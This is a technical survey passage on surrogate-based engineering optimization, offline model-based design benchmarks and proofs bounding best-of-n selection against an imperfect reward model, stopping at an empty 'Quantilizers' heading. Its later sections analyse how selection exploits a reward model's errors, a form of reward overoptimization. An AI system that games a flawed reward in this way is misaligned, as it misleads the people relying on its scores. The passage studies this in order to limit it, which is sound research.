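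A penalty also makes sense when a bad outcome does more harm than a good one does good. Forrester and Keane compare a surrogate to a driver's guess about the bend ahead. The driver chooses a speed for the predicted curve, then subtracts a safety margin in case the guess is wrong, because it may be too late to slow down once the driver sees how sharp the bend is. The margin should be larger on unfamiliar roads.

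*Safe model-based design of experiments using Gaussian processes* (Petsagkourakis and Galvanin, 2020) describes how to plan chemical reactor experiments that are informative about reaction rates. An experiment planned with an inaccurate model could break a safety limit, so the method uses a Gaussian process to estimate the mismatch between the model and the real reactor, and requires each safety constraint to hold with at least a chosen probability. Greater uncertainty therefore rules out more experiments, even though the researchers will measure the results of those they run.

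Breaking a constraint in a simulation does no damage, so Forrester and Keane multiply expected improvement by the probability that a design meets its constraints. If the surrogate predicts a violation, a larger standard error raises this probability, because the prediction is more likely to be wrong. The same uncertainty that makes the design more worth simulating would make it riskier to build.

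### Checking the error estimate

Whether uncertainty earns a bonus or a penalty, its size depends on s, so engineers check s as well as ŷ. The method that Jones and colleagues recommend is leave-one-out cross-validation. They remove one simulated design, predict its performance from the others, and calculate a standardized residual:

(actual performance − predicted performance) / standard error of the prediction

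They repeat this for every design. If the errors are normal and the standard errors are right, about 99.7% of these residuals should lie between −3 and 3. A residual of 6 would mean that the surrogate's prediction was off by six standard errors, far more than expected. To save time, Jones and colleagues don't re-estimate θ, p, μ and σ after each removal, so the removed design still influences its own prediction. They find that this usually makes little difference.

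Jones and colleagues applied the check to 21 evaluations of the Goldstein–Price function, a standard test problem whose values range from single digits to hundreds of thousands. One residual was about 4, and the others tended to fall as the predicted value rose, which suggested a systematic bias. They then refitted the surrogate to the logarithm of the function. The predictions were still mediocre, but every residual lay between −3 and 3. They accepted the model because its standard errors correctly reflected how poor the predictions were. If no transformation had worked, they would not have continued with the method.

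With more data, engineers can leave out larger groups. Forrester and Keane report that leaving out one design at a time gives an almost unbiased estimate of the average error, but the estimate can vary greatly from sample to sample. They cite advice to split the data into five or ten groups instead. A separate set of validation designs would be a cleaner test, but it uses up simulations that could have improved the surrogate. Each infill point also provides a check without requiring an extra simulation, because the engineer has a prediction and a standard error before running the simulation and can compare them with the result. Unlike the initial sample, these checks fall where the search is choosing designs. The engineer then adds the result to the data, re-estimates the parameters and refits the surrogate.

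### When the standard error is too small

Cross-validation can't reveal a feature of the function that doesn't show up at any sampled point. Jones gives the extreme case of a sine wave sampled only at its crests. All the sampled values are 1, so the fitted surrogate is a flat line with σ = 0. If any point is left out, the surrogate fitted to the others predicts it exactly. The standard error and the expected improvement are zero everywhere, so the search stops immediately.

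In less extreme cases the search wastes time or misses the optimum. Jones tried a function whose first few values made it look smooth and almost quadratic, so the standard errors were much too small. Expected improvement led to the global optimum only after an almost exhaustive search around the first peak. An optimistic bound with κ = 5 never found it. Two further evaluations made the standard errors larger, but even five standard errors weren't enough to make the region containing the optimum look promising, and the search never returned there.

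Forrester and Keane found that further infill points corrected the estimate on the function with the shallow dip. The fitted θ fell from 71 to 0.9 after two infill points, which implied an extremely smooth function. After the third, the largest expected improvement anywhere was below 0.0002, and most stopping rules would have ended the search. The fourth raised θ to 19 and increased expected improvement more than a thousandfold, and the search then found the global optimum.

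The original tests of expected improvement also show a milder form of this problem. Jones and colleagues stopped each search when the expected improvement fell below 1% of the best value. The result was within 0.2% of the true optimum on two of their four test functions, but 1.7% and 1.9% away on the other two. On the hardest function, which has six variables, the search stopped after 84 evaluations and would have needed 121 to come within 1%. One reason is that s is calculated as if the fitted parameters were exact, so it tends to be slightly too small. Another is that expected improvement measures only the gain from the next evaluation, not from later ones. When Jones and colleagues required the criterion to hold twice in a row, the two larger errors fell to 0.5% and 0.6%. Forrester and Keane similarly advise setting a very strict threshold and waiting for several consecutive low values.

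A more thorough remedy, which Jones calls the one-stage method, avoids relying only on parameters fitted to the observed data. The engineer supposes that the function reaches a target value at a particular point, and re-estimates the parameters to make that as plausible as possible. After repeating this for many points, the engineer simulates the most plausible one. The method works even for the sine wave, because a surrogate that has to pass through a better value can't be flat. But it is slower on easier problems. On Jones's deceptive function, the general version took 15 evaluations to reach the region of the optimum, compared with 10 for probability of improvement with many targets. It also requires much more calculation. Forrester and Keane's variant may have to adjust 3k + 1 quantities at once for a problem with k variables, so they recommend it mainly when the simulations themselves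 require an extremely large amount of computation.

Underestimating the error s does more lasting harm when nobody measures the chosen point. In an engineering search, the bonus becomes too small, but another simulation may reveal the mistake, as the fourth infill point did for Forrester and Keane. A pessimistic score uses s as a penalty, so underestimating it can let an overrated answer reach the user, with no later measurement to correct the estimate.

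### Many variables

Machine-learning researchers call the combination of a Gaussian process and an infill criterion Bayesian optimization. It becomes difficult when a design has many variables. Forrester and Keane put the usual limit for kriging at around 20 variables, because estimating the parameters takes so much computation. The infill criterion also becomes less useful. *A comparison of optimisation algorithms for high-dimensional particle and astrophysics applications* (2021) explains that the samples are so far apart that uncertainty is high almost everywhere, so the search mostly explores.

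The correlation formula shows how quickly this happens. If each of k variables is scaled to run from 0 to 1, the squared distance between two randomly chosen designs is k/6 on average. If θ is 1 and p is 2 for every variable, two designs at that distance have a correlation of exp(−k/6), which is 0.72 for two variables and 0.04 for 20. By the one-design formula, the standard error is 0.70σ with two variables and 0.999σ with 20. With 20 variables, a simulation therefore provides almost no information about a typical design elsewhere, and s is nearly the same in all unexplored regions.

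The number of variables matters less if only a few of them affect performance. Jones and colleagues describe a kriging model of an integrated circuit with 36 variables that passed the cross-validation checks after 120 simulations. Their usual rule of ten simulations per variable would have required 360, but the engineers expected many variables to be unimportant.

When many variables do matter, engineers can use an infill criterion inside a trust region. Purely local methods have convergence guarantees, but Neufang and colleagues note that they need so many evaluations that people rarely use them for expensive functions without gradients. Eriksson and colleagues combined the two approaches in TuRBO (*Scalable Global Optimization via Local Bayesian Optimization*, 2019). TuRBO can run several searches at once, each with its own Gaussian process and a box-shaped trust region around its best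 design. To choose the next evaluation, it draws a random function from each Gaussian process, finds that function's best point inside the box, and takes the best of these points over all the boxes, which also determines which search gets the evaluation. This rule also favors uncertain designs, because a random function is more likely to reach a very good value where the standard error is large. Running several searches may add little, however, since *Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization over High-Dimensional Search Spaces* (2021) reports that methods of this kind have not improved significantly with more than one trust region.

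TuRBO enlarges its search box after a run of evaluations that improve on the best design and shrinks it after a run of failures, as *Rethinking Trust Region Bayesian Optimization in High Dimensions* (2026) explains. *Comparison of High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization Algorithms on BBOB* (2023) gives typical settings. The sides of the box start at 0.8, on a scale where each variable runs from 0 to 1, and double after three successes in a row, up to a maximum of 1.6. The local search restarts when the sides fall below about 0.008.

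Any improvement counts as a success, even if it is much smaller than the surrogate predicted, so the size of the box depends on progress rather than on the surrogate's accuracy, which the classical ratio ρ measures. Rommel Regis's TRIKE method (2016) is closer to the classical approach. It maximizes expected improvement within a trust region, then resizes the region according to the ratio of actual to expected improvement.

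## Design from a fixed dataset with no new measurements

Trust regions and infill criteria both depend on running new simulations. Some designs, such as proteins and robots, can't be tested during the search because each one would first have to be synthesized or built. Often the engineer has only a file of past designs and their measured performance. Finding a better design from such a file alone is called offline model-based optimization.

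Design from a fixed dataset is the engineering problem closest to best-of-n with a frozen reward model. The surrogate stays fixed during the search, so nothing the search finds can correct it. The match isn't exact, because researchers usually let an offline method submit 128 designs and count only the best, while best-of-n returns one answer. Many offline methods also change a design step by step, which makes them more like iterative refinement.

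An offline search can find a design better than any in the dataset. Suppose performance is the sum of contributions from separate parts, and the dataset contains the best version of each part but never all of them together. If a surrogate learns the separate contributions, the search can use it to find the best combination, but only by considering designs outside the dataset.

### Gradient ascent on a neural network

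The simplest method trains a neural network f̂ to predict performance, then repeatedly moves the design a small distance η in the direction that raises the prediction fastest:

x_{t+1} = x_t + η∇f̂(x_t)

The gradient of the prediction f̂ is the gradient of the true performance f plus the gradient of the error f̂ − f. Each step therefore pushes the design toward overestimated performance as well as better performance, and nothing limits the error far from the measured designs. In a space with dozens of variables, most directions lead away from workable designs.

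The answer-length example shows the effect in one variable. The learned reward is x and the true reward is x − 0.2x². The search starts at x = 0 with η = 0.05, and each step adds 0.05 to the learned reward.

| Steps | Predicted | True |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| 100 | 5 | 0 |
| 200 | 10 | −10 |

A trust-region search would detect the decline by simulation, but an offline search sees only the middle column.

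High average accuracy doesn't prevent this. *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?* (Ma and Zhao, 2026) proves that a surrogate can explain nearly all the variation in performance and still give its highest score to the worst candidate. *Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a stronger result by Balkanski and Singer for a class of convex functions with values between 0 and 1. These functions are easy to minimize with queries, and a model can learn them accurately on average from a manageable number of samples. But no algorithm that has only the samples can guarantee a result much closer than 1/2 to the minimum, because the location of the minimum depends on details that the samples almost never reveal.

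### Conservative objective models

Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization*, train the network to give low predictions for the designs that a search would otherwise overrate. Their method, COMs, works as follows:

1. Take a measured design and run 50 steps of gradient ascent from it on the current network. The network probably overrates the resulting design.
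2. Adjust the network to lower its prediction for that design.
3. In the same adjustment, raise the predictions for measured designs and fit them to the measured values.
4. Repeat until training ends.
5. Start from the best measured design, run 50 steps of gradient ascent on the finished network, and return the result.

If D is the dataset and μ is the distribution of designs that step 1 produces, training minimizes

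α(E_{x∼μ}[f̂(x)] − E_{x∼D}[f̂(x)]) + ½E_{(x,y)∼D}[(f̂(x) − y)²]

Here E is an average, y is a measured value and α sets the strength of the correction. The last term is ordinary regression. The first average lowers predictions where the search ends, and the second keeps predictions on real data from falling with them.

A simplified case shows how large the correction is. Suppose the network could set its prediction for each design independently, and let p(x) be how often design x occurs in the data. Setting the derivative of the objective to zero gives

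f̂(x) = y − α(μ(x)/p(x) − 1)

The correction depends on the ratio of a design's density under the search to its density in the data. With α = 0.5, a design that the search reaches three times as often as it occurs in the data loses 1 point, and one that the search never reaches gains 0.5. The formula sets no lower limit on the prediction for a design absent from the data, but in a real network the predictions for similar designs move together, which limits how far the prediction falls.

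If α is too small, the network still overestimates some designs, and if it is too large, the search can't move away from the data. Trabucco and colleagues adjust α automatically so that the average prediction where the search ends exceeds the average prediction on the data by at most τ. They set τ to 0.5 standard deviations of the measured values for continuous designs and 2 for discrete ones. The final search takes as many steps as the searches in training, so it stays in the region where training has corrected the network.

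The COMs paper also proves that, with a large enough α and some simplifying assumptions about the network, the average prediction for the designs found is no higher than their average true performance. The network can still overrate an individual design, and a design may perform poorly even if its prediction is cautious. But unlike a pessimistic score from a Gaussian process, COMs needs no standard error for each design.

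### Constraining the generator

Another approach leaves the surrogate alone and restricts which designs the search can propose. Conditioning by adaptive sampling (CbAS), which Brookes and colleagues introduced in 2019, begins by fitting a generative model p₀ to the measured designs, so that its samples resemble them. The method then draws samples from the current generator p_t, gives each one the weight

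p₀(x)/p_t(x) × P(f̂(x) ≥ τ)

and refits the generator to the weighted samples. In this formula τ is a performance threshold, and P is the probability, according to the surrogate, that the design reaches it. After several rounds the generator may produce a certain design 100 times as often as p₀ did. The first factor then cuts that design's weight to a hundredth, which cancels the drift. The rounds therefore aim at the original distribution restricted to designs that probably score above τ.

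If the surrogate reports no uncertainty, sampling from this target is equivalent to sampling from p₀ until a design scores at least τ, which is nearly the same as best-of-n. CbAS makes this practical when such designs are too rare to find by repeated sampling. Like best-of-n, it still accepts designs that are plausible under p₀ but overrated by the surrogate.

Some engineers use a plain distance limit instead. In *Physics-Structured Surrogate Modeling and Conformal Robust Multipoint Optimization for Glider Wing Design* (2025), the optimizer may not choose a wing whose distance to its 20 nearest neighbours in the training data exceeds a fixed threshold.

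### Scores on Design-Bench

*Design-Bench* (Trabucco, Geng and colleagues, 2022) compares such methods on eight tasks. Two are to design short DNA strings that bind strongly to a given protein (TF Bind 8 and 10). The others are to design an active molecule (ChEMBL), an image classifier's architecture (NAS), a superconductor with a high critical temperature, the body shapes of two walking robots (Ant and D'Kitty), and the 5,126 weights of a network that controls a hopping robot (Hopper). For most tasks, the dataset given to the methods leaves out the best designs, which in TF Bind 8 are the top half of the strings.

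Each method proposes 128 designs. An evaluator measures them all, and the score is the best result, averaged over eight runs. Scores are scaled so that 0 matches the worst design in the full dataset, including the hidden part, and 1 matches the best. The table includes CMA-ES, a standard evolutionary optimizer that searches an ordinary surrogate.

| Task | Best visible design | Gradient ascent | CMA-ES | CbAS | COMs |
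|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TF Bind 8 | 0.439 | 0.977 | 0.953 | 0.927 | 0.973 |
| TF Bind 10 | 0.467 | 0.657 | 0.670 | 0.651 | 0.730 |
| ChEMBL | 0.605 | 0.307 | 0.085 | 0.473 | 0.633 |
| NAS | 0.436 | 0.433 | 0.985 | 0.683 | 0.459 |
| Superconductor | 0.400 | 0.518 | 0.465 | 0.503 | 0.439 |
| Ant | 0.565 | 0.293 | 1.214 | 0.876 | 0.944 |
| D'Kitty | 0.884 | 0.874 | 0.724 | 0.892 | 0.949 |
| Hopper | 1.000 | 1.035 | 0.604 | 0.141 | 2.056 |

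The simple baselines did better than earlier work had suggested. Trabucco and colleagues judged gradient ascent and CMA-ES each competitive with the specialised methods on four of the eight tasks. But gradient ascent did not beat the best visible design on its other four tasks, while COMs beat that design on all eight. CbAS did worst on Hopper, probably because it is hard for a generator to model thousands of network weights.

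Scoring each method by the best of its 128 designs makes it look better, because finding that design takes 128 true evaluations after the search. In the 2021 paper, the median design from COMs scored 0.519 on Ant and 0.375 on Hopper, both below the best visible design. The median is more relevant for a search that returns a single unchecked answer.

### Newer methods and the evaluators

Qian and colleagues compared 25 methods on five of these tasks in September 2026. Their own method came first, with an average rank of 3.1. It links measured designs into paths of gradual improvement, trains a generative model on the paths, and uses the model to extend them. The second-place method, at 4.8, trains the surrogate to rank designs instead of predicting their values. Reward models already learn from comparisons, so they should have any advantage that ranking brings. COMs ranked 10.3 on average,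 gradient ascent 12.0 and CbAS 16.7.

These ranks don't show how differently the methods fail. Gradient ascent scored higher than COMs on three of the five tasks, but by at most 0.05, while on Ant it scored 0.273 and COMs scored 0.916. In this comparison, COMs' caution lowered scores slightly where the ordinary surrogate was adequate and prevented a very bad result on Ant, where it was not.

The reliability of such scores depends on the evaluator. Six of the benchmark's eight tasks use a simulator, a real training run or a complete table of laboratory measurements. The other two, ChEMBL and Superconductor, use another learned model, though fitted to more data than the methods see. *ExPT* (2023) excluded Superconductor because its evaluator correlated only weakly with the measured values, although Trabucco and colleagues had reported a rank correlation of about 0.92 on held-out data. Superconductor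 is one of the two tasks on which Qian and colleagues' method had the highest score of all 25 methods.

Surana, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident Oracles*, examined learned evaluators for two other tasks, which *Design-Bench* had tried and dropped because the methods scored nearly the same on them. When they retrained the protein task's evaluator with five random seeds, three different methods came first, depending on the seed. On the DNA task, the evaluator gave strings of a single repeated letter scores of 0.78 and 0.86, above the highest measured value of 0.73. One method came first under all five DNA evaluators, yet fewer than 30% of its designs passed basic checks of biological plausibility. Agreement among evaluators trained on the same data is therefore weak evidence that a design is good.

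The same checks show a benefit of CbAS that does not appear in its benchmark scores. In the 2021 comparison, CbAS and gradient ascent scored almost the same on the DNA task (0.694 and 0.695). In Surana and colleagues' tests, over 90% of the designs from CbAS were plausible, against fewer than 30% from gradient ascent. A design counted as plausible if simple properties of its string fell within the usual range of the dataset. The checks therefore show that CbAS stayed near the data, but they do not establish that its designs would work.

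### Proteins at measured distances from the data

Testing designs in the laboratory avoids relying on a learned evaluator. In *Neural network extrapolation to distant regions of the protein fitness landscape*, Fahlberg, Freschlin and colleagues (2023) studied GB1, a small protein that binds to antibodies. Their training data covered nearly all versions of GB1 with one or two mutations. They used eight models to design proteins with exactly 5, 10, 20, 30, 40 or 50 mutations, chose 41 designs for each model and number of mutations, and tested all 1,968 in yeast.

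Every model produced working proteins at five and ten mutations, but success fell sharply beyond ten, where most designs were inactive. Nearly all the five- and ten-mutation designs from the two simplest kinds of model bound more strongly than the natural protein. The most distant working design confirmed individually had 20 mutations and bound much more weakly.

Fahlberg and colleagues also trained 100 convolutional networks that differed only in their random starting weights. The networks agreed closely within two mutations of the natural protein but diverged more and more beyond that, with some predictions too extreme to be credible. Individual networks designed few strong binders with ten mutations. Searching against the 5th percentile of the 100 predictions, a pessimistic score, did about as well as the simplest models. So did searching against the median, which suggests that much of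 the benefit came from averaging out the networks' random differences rather than from pessimism.

Many of the convolutional networks' designs far from the natural protein still folded but no longer bound to antibodies. Fahlberg and colleagues suggest that the networks had mostly learned what makes the protein fold. Near the natural protein, a mutation that stops binding usually does so by disrupting folding, so the training data barely distinguish the two properties. In designs many mutations away, folding is a less reliable sign of binding.

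The ten-mutation limit doesn't apply to every problem. Gonzalez Somermeyer and colleagues used a neural network to design fluorescent proteins, and according to *Machine Learning*, a commentary in the journal *eLife*, the network reached a distant group of working designs in one jump. It did better on one fluorescent protein than on two related ones, so the safe distance can differ even between similar problems.

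### Choosing when to stop

On two tasks, Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues plotted the true performance after every step of the search. Ordinary gradient ascent did well at a hand-tuned number of steps but soon got worse with more, while COMs stayed close to its best performance. Plotting these curves required the true evaluator, which an engineer working offline doesn't have when choosing the number of steps. *Design-Bench* uses 200 steps for gradient ascent and leaves a rule for choosing the number from the data to future work.

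A surrogate that predicts well on held-out designs, even ones somewhat outside the training data, can still guide search poorly further out. Fahlberg and colleagues trained models on proteins with one or two mutations, then tested how well they could identify the 100 best of 121,174 proteins with four. A graph network found the most, regardless of how many picks were allowed. But at five and ten mutations, its designs were less successful than those of the simplest models.

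Qian and colleagues prove that accuracy along the path of the search would be enough. For gradient descent on a convex function, the average of the designs visited misses the minimum by at most

(G + ζ)W/√T + ζW

where G is the steepest slope, W the width of the design space, T the number of steps and ζ the largest error in the surrogate's gradient along the path. If G and W are 1 and ζ is 0.1, the bound is 0.21 after 100 steps and 0.11 after 10,000. With ζ fixed, more steps always tighten it. But a longer path may enter regions where the gradient error is larger, and without new measurements nobody can tell what ζ is. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that their practical method follows this principle without verifying the condition.

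COMs makes the number of steps less critical, but τ then limits how far the search can go, and an engineer can't check τ offline either. The surrogate's own predictions can't replace the missing measurements. Ma and Zhao construct a case with two candidates in which a procedure that treats predictions as measurements certifies the wrong one with probability one. In best-of-n, the engineer must choose n. The winning score never falls as n grows, so it doesn't show when the true reward has begun to fall.

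## Theorems that bound the loss from the reward model's average error

In best-of-n, n limits how badly the selection can go wrong, even when nobody can check the selected answer. If the base model rarely gives an answer, best-of-n with a small n will rarely return it, however much the reward model overrates it. An engineer who knows the reward model's average error on the base model's answers can therefore use n to bound its expected error on the selected answer.

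### The density ratio and the basic bound

As before, p(y) and q(y) are an answer's probabilities under the base model and after selection. Best-of-n can return y only if at least one of the n draws is y. Each draw is y with probability p(y), so the chance that at least one of them is y cannot exceed n·p(y). This gives

q(y)/p(y) ≤ n

The proof works even when scores tie or the same answer comes up twice. If every distinct answer has its own score, there is also an exact formula. Let F be the probability that a base answer scores no higher than y, and F⁻ the probability that it scores strictly lower. Beirami and colleagues show that q(y) = Fⁿ − (F⁻)ⁿ. Since p(y) = F − F⁻, dividing gives the form that Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment*, use:

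q(y)/p(y) = Fⁿ⁻¹ + Fⁿ⁻²F⁻ + … + (F⁻)ⁿ⁻¹

The sum has n terms, each at most 1, and is close to n only for answers at the very top of the ranking. With n = 100, selection makes an answer at the 99th percentile about 37 times more likely and one at the 90th percentile over 300 times less likely.

Now let ε be the root-mean-square error of the reward model on the base model's answers, so that ε² is the average of (r̂ − r*)² under p. An average absolute error is never larger than the root-mean-square error, and selection can raise the average squared error at most n times. Therefore

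average of |r̂ − r*| on the selected answer ≤ √(n × ε²) = ε√n

If rewards run from 0 to 1 and ε is 0.05, the bound is 0.2 at n = 16 and 0.5 at n = 100. At n = 400 it reaches 1, the largest error possible on this scale, so it gives no information.

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives a tighter bound, in which the error is at most ε times the square root of the average density ratio under q. Mroueh calculated the χ² divergence of best-of-n, which is the average of (q/p − 1)² under the base model, as (n − 1)²/(2n − 1). Adding 1 gives the average density ratio, n²/(2n − 1), which is about n/2. The bound is therefore εn/√(2n − 1), which stays informative until n is about 800.

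The table compares both bounds with an invented reward model that is exactly right on all but 1 in 400 answers. The answers it gets wrong are worthless, but it gives them the top score of 1. Its root-mean-square error is also 0.05.

| n | ε√n | Tighter bound | Actual error of the invented model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.04 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.22 |
| 400 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.63 |

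For any particular n, some reward models come closer to the bound. If the top-scoring 1.26% of answers are each overrated by 0.45 and the rest are scored correctly, ε is again 0.05 and the expected error at n = 100 is 0.32. A reward model that is wrong by 0.05 on every answer also has ε = 0.05, but its error on the selected answer is 0.05 at every n. Because ε is the same for both models, a bound that uses only ε has to be large enough to cover the first model's error.

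### Regret and coverage

The basic bound limits the gap between the selected answer's score and its true reward, but not how much worse the answer is than one a better search could have found. To measure that shortfall, *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) compares best-of-n with a comparator, a hypothetical model that gives better answers. The regret is the comparator's average true reward minus the search's.

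The result depends on how often the base model gives the comparator's answers. If π(y) is the comparator's probability of giving answer y, Huang and colleagues define the coverage coefficient as

C = the average of π(y)/p(y), with y drawn from π

If the base model is right one time in ten and the comparator returns a random correct answer, C is 10. A larger C means worse coverage. With rewards between 0 and 1, and n at least some multiple of C·log(1/ε), they prove that

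regret ≲ C·log(1/ε)/n + ε√n

where ≲ leaves out a constant factor. The term with C falls as n grows, because the search is more likely to draw a good answer. The term ε√n, the cost of exploiting the reward model's errors, rises.

The proof can be outlined in three steps:

1. Cap the comparator so that it makes no answer more than M times likelier than the base model does. By Markov's inequality, at most a share C/M of the comparator's answers exceed the cap, so the cap costs at most C/M in reward.
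2. Imitate the capped comparator by drawing answers from the base model and accepting each with probability π(y)/(M·p(y)), using the capped π. All n draws fail with probability at most e^(−n/M), which is ε if n = M·log(1/ε). Nobody can run this procedure, because the comparator is imaginary. But best-of-n takes the highest score from the same n draws, so its learned reward is at least as high.
3. Convert learned rewards back to true ones. This costs at most ε√n for best-of-n and ε√M for the capped comparator.

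Adding these two terms gives the theorem's regret bound. The sum is smallest when n is about (2C·log(1/ε)/ε)^(2/3), where it is proportional to (C·ε²·log(1/ε))^(1/3). With C = 10, ε = 0.01 and the missing constant set to 1, the best n is about 439 and the bound is 0.31. With ε = 0.05, the best n is about 113 and the bound is 0.80, which is nearly useless on a scale from 0 to 1.

### Why tuned best-of-n can miss the optimum

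Some regret is unavoidable for any method that uses only the scores. Suppose a group of answers with base probability 1/C is scored ε√C too low and all other scores are correct. The reward model's root-mean-square error is then exactly ε. A comparator that always answers from this group has coverage coefficient C and gains ε√C, but the scores don't show which group is underrated. Huang and colleagues prove that, for every such method and any C of at least 16 that the base model allows, some case has a regret of at least ¼ε√C.

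Best-of-n can do considerably worse. For any n, Huang and colleagues construct a case with good coverage in which its regret is at least about ε^(2/3), ignoring logarithms. If ε is 0.001, this bound is about 0.01, ten times the unavoidable regret of order 0.001. In this case, when n is small, no method has enough answers to compete with the comparator. When n is large, the search finds rare answers that the reward model overrates, and the regret grows like ε√n. Best-of-n has only one setting, so an engineer can't draw more candidates without also selecting more aggressively.

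There is an exception when the comparator makes no answer more than C_∞ times as likely as the base model does, and C_∞ is not much larger than C. Tuned best-of-n then has a regret of at most about ε√(C_∞·log(1/ε)), which is close to optimal. This covers tasks where every answer is either right or wrong, because a comparator that returns a random correct answer raises the probability of every correct answer by the same factor, so C_∞ = C.

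When quality comes in degrees, C_∞ can be much larger than C. For example, if a comparator draws 99.9% of its answers from the base model's best tenth and 0.1% from a group that the base model produces once in a million tries, its C is about 11 and its C_∞ is 1,000.

### InferenceTimePessimism

To separate the amount of sampling from the strength of selection, Huang and colleagues designed an algorithm called InferenceTimePessimism. It aims for the distribution q that maximizes

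(average of r̂ under q) − β × ½ × (average of (q/p − 1)² under p)

The penalty is half the χ² divergence, and β sets its strength. The solution has a simple form:

q(y) = p(y) × max(0, (r̂(y) − λ)/β)

An answer that scores below the cutoff λ is never selected. Above λ, an answer's density ratio increases linearly with its score. λ is chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose the base model gives only four answers, each a quarter of the time. The table shows how often the ideal distribution returns each one.

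| Score | β = 0.05 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 100% | 75% | 58% |
| 0.7 | 0% | 25% | 33% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 0% | 8% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

In practice the algorithm has to work from samples:

1. Draw n answers and score them.
2. Choose λ so that the weights max(0, (r̂ − λ)/β) average 1 over these answers. This takes little more than sorting the scores.
3. Draw a fresh batch of n answers. Go through them in order, accepting each with probability equal to its weight divided by the largest weight that any score could have.
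4. Return the first accepted answer. If there is none, return one further draw from the base model.

The χ² penalty matches the way Huang and colleagues measure error. By Cauchy–Schwarz, the reward model's average error under q is at most ε√C_q, where C_q is the average density ratio of q. By the AM–GM inequality, this is at most βC_q/2 + ε²/(2β). The penalty equals β(C_q − 1)/2, so subtracting it and a constant that doesn't depend on q from the average score gives a lower bound on the average true reward. The algorithm maximizes this lower bound instead of the score, which is why its name refers to pessimism.

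The regret guarantee follows in one more step. The chosen q has at least as high a penalized score as the comparator, whose average score is at most ε√C below its true reward. Combining the inequalities gives

regret ≤ ε√C + βC/2 + ε²/(2β)

Setting β = ε/√C makes the right side 2ε√C, which is within a constant factor of the unavoidable regret. With ε = 0.01 and C = 10, the right side is about 0.06. This calculation is for the ideal distribution, but Huang and colleagues prove that the sampled version achieves the same bound up to a constant factor once n is somewhat larger than 1/β, which is about 316 in this example. They also prove that any method needs on the order of 1/ε samples to reach the optimum.

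Taking more samples doesn't make the selection more aggressive, because the target distribution doesn't depend on n. Its density ratio never exceeds 1 + 1/β, whereas the limit for best-of-n is n. Extra samples only make λ more accurate and step 3 less likely to run out of candidates. The true reward can still fall as n grows if it starts above the guaranteed level, but Huang and colleagues point out that it can't fall below it.

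KL divergence would be a less effective penalty than χ². It makes the density ratio grow exponentially with the score, so sampling from the resulting distribution can take around e^(1/β) draws. For β = 0.1 that is about 22,000, while the χ² version needs a small multiple of 10. With the KL penalty, regret can also be worse than optimal for every choice of β.

Conservative objective models, the offline design method from the previous section, lower a design's predicted score in proportion to its density ratio minus 1. The χ² penalty works similarly, penalizing a small increase in an answer's probability at a rate of β(q/p − 1). Neither method needs a standard error for each candidate. But the best β depends on ε and C, which an engineer usually doesn't know. In Huang and colleagues' tests, the gain over best-of-n was also often too small to be statistically significant.

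### Measuring success by win rate

In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) reach a more favourable conclusion about best-of-n. They object to squared error as a measure of the reward model's quality because doubling every score changes the squared error but not the best-of-n winner. A second problem is that developers train reward models on comparisons, so there may be no true numerical reward from which to calculate a squared error.

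The measure of a reward model's error is its disagreement rate d, the share of pairs of base answers that it puts in the wrong order. A pair tied in only one of the two rankings, the true one or the reward model's, counts as half an error. The measure of the search's performance is its win rate, the probability that its answer is truly better than a fresh answer from the base model, with ties counting half. The base model's own win rate is therefore 50%.

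The density ratio bound applies here too. Selection can make any answer at most n times likelier, so the selected answer's learned and true win rates differ by at most n·d. There is no square root because d is a plain average, not a root mean square. Sriraman and Block prove that the shortfall in win rate against a comparator satisfies

shortfall ≲ n·d·log(1/d) + excess(n/log(1/d))

where excess(M) is the sum, over all answers, of max(0, π(y) − M·p(y)). It is the part of the comparator's probability that lies above a cap of M times the base probability. For the comparator with C_∞ = 1,000, excess(100) is only 0.0009, so a search with a density ratio of at most 100 can come very close to it.

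They also prove that every method has some case where its shortfall is at least about the smallest value of M·d + excess(M), so tuned best-of-n is optimal up to a logarithm. To build the bad case, they take the answers that the method makes at most twice as likely as the base model does, which always account for at least half of the base model's probability. They pick a set of these answers with base probability d and suppose that the true reward ranks the set much higher than the reward model does. The method returns answers from the set at most 2d of the time, while a comparator can return them far more often. The loss here comes from good answers that the reward model underrates, not from bad answers that it overrates.

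### Top-quantile sampling

Tuned best-of-n still gets worse if n is too large. Sriraman and Block avoid this by drawing n answers and returning a random one from the top n/M (rounded up) by learned reward. With n = 1,000 and M = 10, the search picks at random from the 100 highest-scoring answers.

As n grows, this approaches sampling from the base model's top 1/M of answers. No answer becomes more than M times likelier, so M limits exploitation. The number of samples n affects only how accurately the search locates the top 1/M. The guarantee is

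shortfall ≲ excess(M) + M·d + 1/n

When there are no ties, the average rank in the top 1/M gives a learned win rate of 1 − 1/(2M). The true win rate is therefore at least

1 − 1/(2M) − M·d − 1/n

Suppose the reward model misorders a fraction d = 2% of pairs. The best choice is then M = 5, which guarantees a true win rate of 80% with unlimited samples and 79% with 100 samples. Best-of-n has a win rate of n/(n + 1) under the learned reward, so its true win rate is at least n/(n + 1) − n·d. This lower bound peaks at 74% for n = 6 and is negative, and therefore uninformative, at n = 100.

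If the opponent is another model, the M·d and excess(M) terms are multiplied by L, the largest ratio of the opponent's probability of giving an answer to the base model's. The sampling term also becomes √(M/n), which shrinks more slowly as n grows. Developers still have to choose M. Sriraman and Block expect best-of-n to remain the dominant method when nobody needs a guarantee that holds for every n.

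### Quantilizers

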